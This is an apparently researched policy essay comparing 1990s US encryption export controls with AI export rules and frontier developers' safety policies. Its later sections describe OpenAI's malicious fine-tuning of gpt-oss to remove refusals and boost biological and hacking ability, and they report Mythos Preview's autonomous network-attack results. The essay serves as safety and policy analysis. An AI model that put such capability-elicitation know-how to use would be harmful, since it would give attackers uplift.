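A key of n bits is a string of n ones and zeros, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. An eavesdropper can always try them one by one, and each extra bit doubles the work. The table is based on a machine that tries 88 billion keys a second, as fast as one a campaign group built in 1998.

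| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

In the early 1990s the State Department generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies could get some products that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's 56-bit cipher for unclassified data. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, which IBM reportedly shortened after talking to the NSA. Critics suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could still break.

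Foreign customers often got a weaker version of an American product. Netscape, for example, offered a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys elsewhere. Software companies complained that making two versions was impractical, so the export limit could also weaken the encryption Americans used.

### The evidence against the limits

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email that soon used 128-bit keys. Copies quickly reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years over possible illegal exports, then dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. The export rules also didn't cover printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of the source code for a later version of PGP and rebuilt the program from it.

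The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a study of encryption policy in 1996. Most of its authors had security clearances and had heard the classified arguments. They concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and they thought the policy could be debated sensibly without access to classified information. They wanted the government to relax export controls in stages, starting with 56-bit products, but not to abolish them.

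Surveys of foreign products provided another argument against the controls. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. This is good evidence that a determined buyer could get strong encryption without American help, but much weaker evidence of how many people were using it or how well the products worked.

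The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built its machine to show how weak DES was. The machine took less than a year to build and cost less than $250,000. In July 1998 it found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would take nearly five days. Six months later, the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers found another key in just under 23 hours, according to EFF (1999).

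PGP and the surveys were evidence that strong encryption had spread. EFF's machine instead showed that the controls did more harm than officials had admitted. A foreign bank that relied on 56-bit keys was exposed to the NSA and to any criminal group with a quarter of a million dollars. Later in 1998 the government allowed exports of 56-bit products to nearly every country, but by then a careful customer would have wanted a longer key.

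### No formal route to a decision

Exporters of encryption could never use the foreign availability test to challenge the controls. While encryption was on the Munitions List, the law did not require officials to consider foreign supply.

In November 1996 the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, where the foreign availability test would normally have applied. President Clinton's order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), also exempted the encryption it moved from that test. He had decided that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that neither the public nor the courts could examine the facts about foreign supply without exposing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could consider foreign products when deciding on a licence, but did not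 have to act on what he found. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* still excludes encryption that moved from the Munitions List under that order.

The exclusion can be reasonably defended, because the test depends on whether a target country can obtain a comparable product, whereas the NSA probably cared more about what most people used by default. A few good foreign products would not have changed those defaults much. But the government did not replace the test with a better one. Nobody had to say how far encryption would have to spread before the controls ended, and companies that wanted to use the evidence had to take it to politicians.

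The government first offered companies a bargain based on key recovery, in which a third party would hold a spare key that police could obtain. From late 1996, a company could export products with 56-bit encryption if it promised to develop a recovery system within two years. Businesses and privacy groups objected to the government deciding who would hold the keys and who could use them, and in 1998 the government dropped the condition. Several committees in Congress backed bills to free exports, although the House committees on the armed services and intelligence wanted much more restrictive versions. None of the bills became law, but they were still pending in September 1999, when the White House announced that it would grant most of what the companies wanted.

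The courts, meanwhile, were considering whether the controls violated the right to free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had sued as a graduate student for the right to publish the source code of a cipher without a licence. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before the speech occurs. The court later withdrew that ruling to hear the case again. Other federal judges upheld the controls. The Congressional Research Service says the outcome generally depended on whether a judge saw the software as expression or as a working device. Clinton had taken the second view in his order, stating that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity".

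None of these judges had to decide whether encryption had spread too far to contain. Bernstein could have won or lost regardless of whether the NSA's controls were working or people abroad already had his cipher.

### The January 2000 rule

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January. After a technical review, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers. They could also export retail products, which the rule defined partly by sales method and volume, to foreign governments. Exporting other products to governments still required a licence. The rule kept the restrictions on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

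Publicly available source code had the easiest terms. If programmers charged no licence fee or royalty for commercial use, they could put their code online without any review. They only had to send the bureau its internet address, or a copy, by the time they posted it, and could do so by email. Posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country, apparently because an author cannot control who copies a public file. Foreign companies could build products from the code without asking the bureau.

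The government had therefore stopped trying to keep encryption from most customers, but it still tried to keep specialised products from foreign governments. American companies worried that the European Union (EU) would let its own firms trade encryption freely, and the Bureau of Export Administration promised to make sure that Americans were not at a disadvantage. In October 2000 the bureau narrowed the remaining restriction by dropping the distinction between government and other customers for 23 countries, including the EU's members. Foreign competition had influenced the decision after all, without any formal finding that such competition existed.

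### Did the controls fail, or buy time?

People who think the controls failed can point to PGP. By the mid-1990s any competent group that wanted strong encryption could have it, and these were presumably the groups whose messages the NSA most wanted to read. Defenders of the controls can answer that most people use whatever comes with their software. PGP was awkward to use, and for much of the decade the foreign versions of popular American programs had keys that the NSA could break. On this view the controls gave the NSA years of intelligence, even though it was bound to lose in the end.

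The second argument seems right about what the controls did, but it may overstate how much of the delay they caused. Most web traffic stayed unencrypted for years after 2000, even though the legal obstacle had mostly gone. Websites had other reasons not to encrypt, such as cost and inconvenience, and many of these would have applied in the 1990s too.

The loss to the agencies was also smaller than they had feared, partly because they found other methods. The government planned an FBI-run technical centre to help police deal with encryption. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the NSA had been collecting unencrypted communications in bulk, hacking into systems, and sneaking backdoors into hardware and technical standards. Techdirt's *Security Researchers Find RSA Even More Completely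 Compromised By The NSA* (2014) recounts a Reuters report that the agency paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a weakened standard the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

These substitutes made weak encryption harder for customers to recognise. Licence limits were public, so a foreign customer could at least know that a 40-bit product was weak, but could not know that a product had been secretly weakened. The old limits also left vulnerabilities. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick some browsers and websites into using export-strength keys from the 1990s, because many servers still accepted them.

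Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what the NSA learned from it, which is still secret. Delay was probably easier to justify in the early 1990s, when few people shopped or banked online and weak keys put little at risk. By 1998 online commerce was growing quickly and a campaign group could afford to break DES, so another year of delay did more harm than before and probably helped the agencies less.

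### Attacks on encryption in December 2026

In 2026 the US government was trying to hold back methods of breaking encryption. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Google had also reported faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent. The labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the labs paused.

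On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards for ciphers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement did not mention a pause, and AFP took it to mean that the tests were continuing.

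Secrecy is hard to maintain here because the remedy reveals information. A software company can often fix a flaw before explaining it, but a weakness in a cipher's mathematics can't be patched. Everyone who uses the cipher has to switch to another, and a warning about which cipher to abandon shows attackers where to look. The government named no algorithms, but Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected encryption library, inferred a likely candidate from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance. Even the news that a weakness exists may help a rival lab, because it suggests that a long and expensive search would find something.

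The harm from publishing an attack on a cryptographic scheme depends on who is using the scheme. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an AI-assisted attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production systems, so publishing it mainly warned people against adopting HAWK. By contrast, publishing an attack on a widely used cipher could give attackers a method years before everyone has replaced the cipher.

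Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT, supports this kind of care over disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within "national borders or a handful of AI laboratories". If American labs slow down, their adversaries may find the same weaknesses while defenders know less. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, although her argument does not depend on it.

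Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which is some evidence for her view. The evidence would be stronger if they had found the same ones, but they do not say in their statement that they did. Her argument also does not establish how long other labs would take. A pause cannot stop a rival from making its own discovery, but it leaves less for the rival to steal. If a foreign lab were a year behind, that year could be very valuable because defenders know how to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

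Even a successful delay would not protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded. That person can keep them until a method of reading them becomes available, and moving to a new cipher protects only later messages. Soghoian also worries that vague warnings will lead organisations to rush upgrades that take important systems offline.

The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose the security flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Officials and companies therefore seem to be deciding case by case when to say more. They could wait until most users have changed ciphers, which will probably be well after the two labs have finished.

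## AI rules that lapse when a capability is already public

The US encryption rule of 2000 was most lenient towards source code that anyone could download. Several AI rules and company policies follow similar reasoning. They restrict a model or require safeguards for it, but relax those limits once somebody else has released something comparable.

The case for letting these rules lapse rests on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Suppose a developer holds back a model that could help attackers, and a rival then publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Attackers can now use the rival's model, so the first developer's restraint prevents much less harm (L in the break-even rule), but the developer still gives up as much as before (C).

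### The moving threshold in the US Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned exports of advanced computer chips, but it also created a control on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes an exception for recipients headquartered in allied and partner countries.

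Weights that a developer had published were exempt, however large the model. The rule also left out any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one. The real threshold was therefore the higher of two levels:

threshold = max(10²⁶ operations, level of the best open-weight model)

Goodman and colleagues proposed much the same floor for supercomputers in 1995. The foreign availability test requires a formal finding, whereas the Diffusion Rule included the comparison in its definition of a controlled item.

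The second level had no effect when the rule came out, because Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, one of the biggest open-weight models at the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than 40% of the fixed threshold of 10²⁶. If somebody had later published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the rule would have stopped covering closed models trained with between 1 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming a model's power is measured by the number of operations used to train it.

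The number of operations used to train a model is a rough measure of its power, much as MTOPS was for computers. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, so a new model below 10²⁶ operations may be more dangerous than an older one above it. Comparing overall performance can also mislead, because a closed model trained specially for biology could be worse than the best open model at most tasks but much better at the dangerous one.

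Because published weights were exempt, a company might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to release them to the whole world. This loophole was fairly small, since few companies would give away a very expensive model to avoid applying for a licence. Closing it by controlling publication would probably have revived the free speech dispute over encryption code.

The exemption was consistent with advice that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, gave in July 2024. The NTIA advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being, because it thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, and act if they grew. It also wanted officials to judge open weights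 by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology.

Companies did not have to comply with the Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and damage relations with countries in the less favoured tiers. These objections mostly concerned chips and the ranking of countries, so they are not evidence against the moving threshold, which was never tried. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against particular models through an order to one company.

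### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would cover the core technology of models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also reports a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the same number as in the US rule. It suggests that a model could qualify on size or rank without being trained on important data, which would make the control much broader.

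China's commerce ministry says the proposed export controls would not cover technologies already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This exemption is narrower than the one in the American Diffusion Rule, under which one company's closed model could be exempt because another company had published a better one. As the ministry describes the Chinese draft, the technology itself has to be public, so the release of an equally good American model would not exempt a Chinese one.

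A Chinese model could still become exempt from the control by falling in the rankings. Suppose it is eighth in the world and below the size thresholds, and three American companies then launch better closed models. It drops to eleventh and the control lapses, although nobody has published anything and the model is as dangerous as before. Conversely, because there will always be a top ten, a Chinese model in it could remain under control even after public models had matched every dangerous ability it has.

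A ranking makes more sense for protecting a commercial lead than for safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that in recent years the export catalogue has mostly listed technologies that give China leverage over other countries. The commerce ministry gives safety reasons, such as the risk that terrorists or other groups could use AI that writes malicious code by itself. Both motives may be real, but they call for different thresholds.

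The exemption for public technology covers only what has already been released. For future open-source work, the ministry promises automatic licensing, which would let companies export once they have registered. If this covers the full weights of the largest models, the draft would restrict open releases little more than the American encryption rule restricted public source code, which only required programmers to send an email. Otherwise, the government could stop a developer from publishing. The consultation ended on 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which ChinaTalk calls unprecedented for a draft.

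China's decision also affects other countries' rules. Chinese developers are among the main suppliers of open-weight models, so every rule that lapses when a comparable capability is public depends on what they publish. If they stopped publishing, the best open-weight model would improve more slowly, and restrictions elsewhere would last longer even if no one changed them.

### Company policies on rivals' releases

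The leading AI developers have voluntary safety policies that define dangerous capability levels and promise safeguards for models that reach them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each had to consider what to do if a rival reaches such a level without safeguards.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit clause. OpenAI may lower its requirements for a type of dangerous capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with that type of capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

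Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared, quoting a one-sentence version in which OpenAI says that it "may adjust" its requirements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement that sentence comes from, immediately lists the conditions for doing so. Without them, the sentence sounds like permission to copy the least careful competitor. The conditions seem to limit how far safeguards can fall. If every developer followed them, each could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer, but no lower. The weakness is that a single careless newcomer can lower that limit for everyone.

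OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A dangerous release elsewhere could therefore change an ordinary decision without OpenAI having to announce that it had lowered a requirement. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions, so an outsider might still notice.

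Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the critical level for hacking.

Anthropic has made a more general change to its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. A footnote in later versions allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival had passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors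 from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers do not, because those with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic may therefore argue that a model is acceptable partly because its risk is small next to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it has to explain how it compares with competitors, what benefits would come from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. It also promises to admit when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. The word "unavoidably" matters because a developer should not be able to use a risk it could have helped prevent as an excuse.

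Competitors can also make Anthropic's policy stricter. Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to at least match them. These promises do not apply to a model that is very good at hacking but cannot automate AI research.

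Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) includes comparison with other models among several factors for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind writes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It does not promise to stay more protective than other developers or to disclose when it has relied on this argument. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

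The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a similar exemption for security. Companies that sign it agree to protect their models' weights from theft, except for models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The code's other duties still apply to those models, including assessing their risks and going ahead only if the risks are acceptable. A company can do a lighter assessment of a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one, but only if the earlier model's risks were acceptable, which rules out comparison with another company's dangerous release.

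| Policy | What a rival's release can change | Who decides | Evidence | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Required safeguards, which must stay above the rival's | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Confirmation of the rival's release, and an assessment of overall risk | Public announcement |
| Anthropic | Whether a model's risk is acceptable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument plays a major role | Comparison with competitors' capabilities and safeguards | Risk report every three to six months, with redactions |
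| Google DeepMind | Whether a model's risk is acceptable, and how well to secure its weights | An internal "governance function" | Capabilities and safeguards of other public models | No announcement required |
| EU code | Whether weights need protection from theft | The developer, with the EU's AI Office able to check | A more capable model that anyone can download | Report to the AI Office, and a public summary if necessary |

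Anthropic's leaders need approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, to accept the marginal risk argument. This makes the argument harder to use casually. The other two companies leave the decision to insiders, although OpenAI's board can review its leaders' decision. None of the three needs an outsider to confirm that the rival's model is as dangerous as the company believes.

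A developer can most easily confirm that a capability is already public when an open-weight model has it, because anyone can test the model and its safeguards offer little protection. A rival's closed model may have monitoring that outsiders cannot see, so a developer could easily be wrong to infer weak safeguards from a few successful misuse attempts.

Google DeepMind's approach to security raises a further problem. It may accept weaker protection for a model's weights if similarly capable public models have weaker security. Some of those may be closed models whose weights nobody has stolen yet. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of losing its weights to thieves and Google DeepMind has a 5% chance. If the two thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least one of the models is

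1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 24%

If Google DeepMind relaxes its security to the rival's level, the chance rises to 36%. A poorly protected model is therefore a much weaker reason to relax security than a downloadable one, for which the chance is already 100%. The American and European exemptions correctly apply only when the weights are actually public.

### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI had to judge the marginal risk of its own weights in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Because it could not withdraw them later, it would have learned very little from testing the finished models with their safeguards on. Its researchers instead tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

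The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. To improve its biological abilities, they rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. To improve its hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

The researchers then compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger for both biology and hacking, and found that gpt-oss performed worse. They also compared it with open-weight models that were already public, including DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Next to these, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological ability available to the public, but it did not substantially advance it. On most of the biology tests, the existing open models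 came close to the modified gpt-oss without any malicious training.

The second comparison probably overstated the gap between gpt-oss and its competitors, if there was one at all, because an attacker could also fine-tune the existing models. But OpenAI's researchers had limited time, while attackers can work on downloaded weights for years with methods that did not exist in 2025. Under OpenAI's own framework, the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities is a lower bound on what the model can do.

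A small gain on a test can also mean a larger gain for an attacker. If an attack has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time. Raising the rate to 95% per step raises overall success to 60%, which makes a successful attack about 1.7 times as likely. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which shrinks the difference, but a developer that reports only a small gain in test scores still needs to explain how much harm the gain could cause.

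The comparison with o3 did not depend on other companies' releases. If the modified model had reached OpenAI's High level, it would have been unsafe even with other open models almost as good, though it might have added less danger. The comparison with other open models would have been a much weaker reason to publish on its own.

### How small increases add up

A test of marginal risk can approve every release in a series and still allow a large total increase. Suppose that the risk from public AI models is 100, and that a regulator accepts any release that adds no more than 5% to it. The first developer takes the risk to 105. The second starts from there and takes it to 110.25. After ten such releases it is

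100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

If each release adds 5%, the total rises by 63% after ten releases and more than doubles after fifteen. The test can never detect this accumulated increase, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

This calculation assumes that every release adds to the risk from earlier ones, but many do not. If ten developers publish models with nearly the same abilities in the same month, each may appear to increase risk by 5% over the old baseline. Together they might add only slightly more than 5%, because an attacker gains little from having ten copies of the same help. The total increase is larger if the models help with different kinds of attack. Developers who test at the same time also cannot see how much each other's models add.

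Defences can lower the risk between releases. If each release raises the risk by 5% and defenders then remove 4% of the new total, ten releases raise it by about 8%. If defenders remove 2%, the increase is 33%. The marginal test is therefore safer for capabilities that defenders can respond to quickly, such as finding flaws in software that updates itself, than for those that take many years to defend against.

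A fixed baseline limits how much risk can accumulate across releases. The regulator compares the risk after each release with the risk on a chosen date and caps the total increase at, say, 25%. The first four releases pass because they raise the risk to about 22% above the baseline, and the fifth fails because it would raise it to 28%.

All three companies already use fixed baselines in some of their definitions of dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind compares the help a model gives attackers with the help they would have in a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons refer to the tools available in 2021. Under these definitions, a model can be classed as dangerous even if other dangerous models already exist. But when the companies decide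 what to do about such a model, they allow comparisons with whatever is public at the time, so the fixed baselines don't limit how far the danger grows.

Developers have an understandable reason to let a rule lapse once a capability is public. Suppose other companies have already raised the risk from 100 to 130, past the fixed limit of 125, and a developer has a model that would raise it to 131. The limit forbids the developer from releasing the model, but withholding it would prevent only one point of the 31-point increase. The developer would lose customers and perhaps influence over the industry's standards, while attackers continued to use the models already released.

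A fixed limit is still the better rule for a government that can refuse every developer, because the fifth release never happens and the risk stays at 122. A single developer cannot prevent the others from releasing. The marginal argument is often correct for each company deciding alone, but if they all follow it, they can end up with a risk that none of them would have chosen. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem and wants outside bodies to judge all the relevant developers, though it has not promised to behave as if such bodies existed.

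A weaker form of the argument relies on releases that have not happened. A developer might say that a rival will publish a similar model in four months anyway, so its own release only brings the harm forward by that long. That can be a fair way to estimate the harm, but defenders may need those months, and the release can speed up rivals, who can study the weights or build on them. If several developers each predict that another is about to publish, they can also make the prediction come true by acting on it. OpenAI's clause avoids some of these problems by requiring confirmation that a rival's dangerous system exists, although the system does not have to be public.

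## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted release from April to August 2026

A developer that expects rivals to catch up can help defenders prepare before that happens, instead of treating it as a reason to release its own model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too good at hacking for general release. The company gave early access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before other companies had similar models.

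### What the model could do

Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from its general skill at coding and reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Other labs were working on the same skills, so their models were likely to gain the same ability. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

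The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could solve any tasks at that level before April 2025. A harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

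In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in 3 of 10. With only ten runs each, the rise from three to six could be partly luck, so the second simulation is probably better evidence of improvement.

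AISI's simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. The model started with access to the network, no defenders tried to stop it, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI's shorter tasks had become too easy to show how good the best models were. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so AISI could not tell how long a task the model could handle.

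### Was the ability overstated?

Some security researchers suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding flaws in software from building exploits that use them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on building exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they relied on results for the early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

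The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations published about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Australia's varroa managers had the opposite problem when a count stayed flat because people were searching less.

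Mythos Preview was much less useful to the developers of curl, a code library that several AI tools had already checked. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Curl is a demanding test, but code checked so often may have few flaws left for any tool to find. AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised, though recognising them may be much easier than finding them.

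Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws is "just not true". His objection does not cover exploits, so it is mostly compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion that the model was a large advance in building exploits and an uncertain one in finding flaws. Epoch AI adds that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, which saves defenders a lot of work. If Schneier and Epoch AI are right, Anthropic was mainly containing the ability to build exploits, because the ability to find flaws had already spread.

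### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its early access programme Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in addition to the $100 million in free use. It meant the restriction to be temporary. It did not plan to offer Mythos Preview itself to the public, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous uses.

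On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements, because every additional user makes a leak more likely. At least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security.

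The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by 22 May, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it reported 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious.

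Repairs to open-source software were much slower. The figures below come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026) in May and updated by Anthropic (2026) in November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

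This probably makes the situation look worse than it was. The totals include minor flaws, flaws that other Claude models found, and more than 3,000 reports Anthropic sent without an outside check. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and may decide a real flaw is not worth fixing. The dashboard also leaves out the partners' own code, and companies can repair their own software faster. Anthropic says users of one of its public tools patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though a patch protects only the people who install it.

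Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had patches in the spring, and complained that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic says patching is slow because people have to check each report and then write and test a fix, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The November figures are consistent with Anthropic's explanation, since maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports but patched only 629 flaws.

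Glasswing's partners made use of the delay. Open-source projects benefited less, because finding more flaws does not help much when nobody has time to fix them. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access.

### The US order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for trusted Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. With Fable 5, it now tried to withhold only the model's most dangerous abilities from the public, rather than the whole model.

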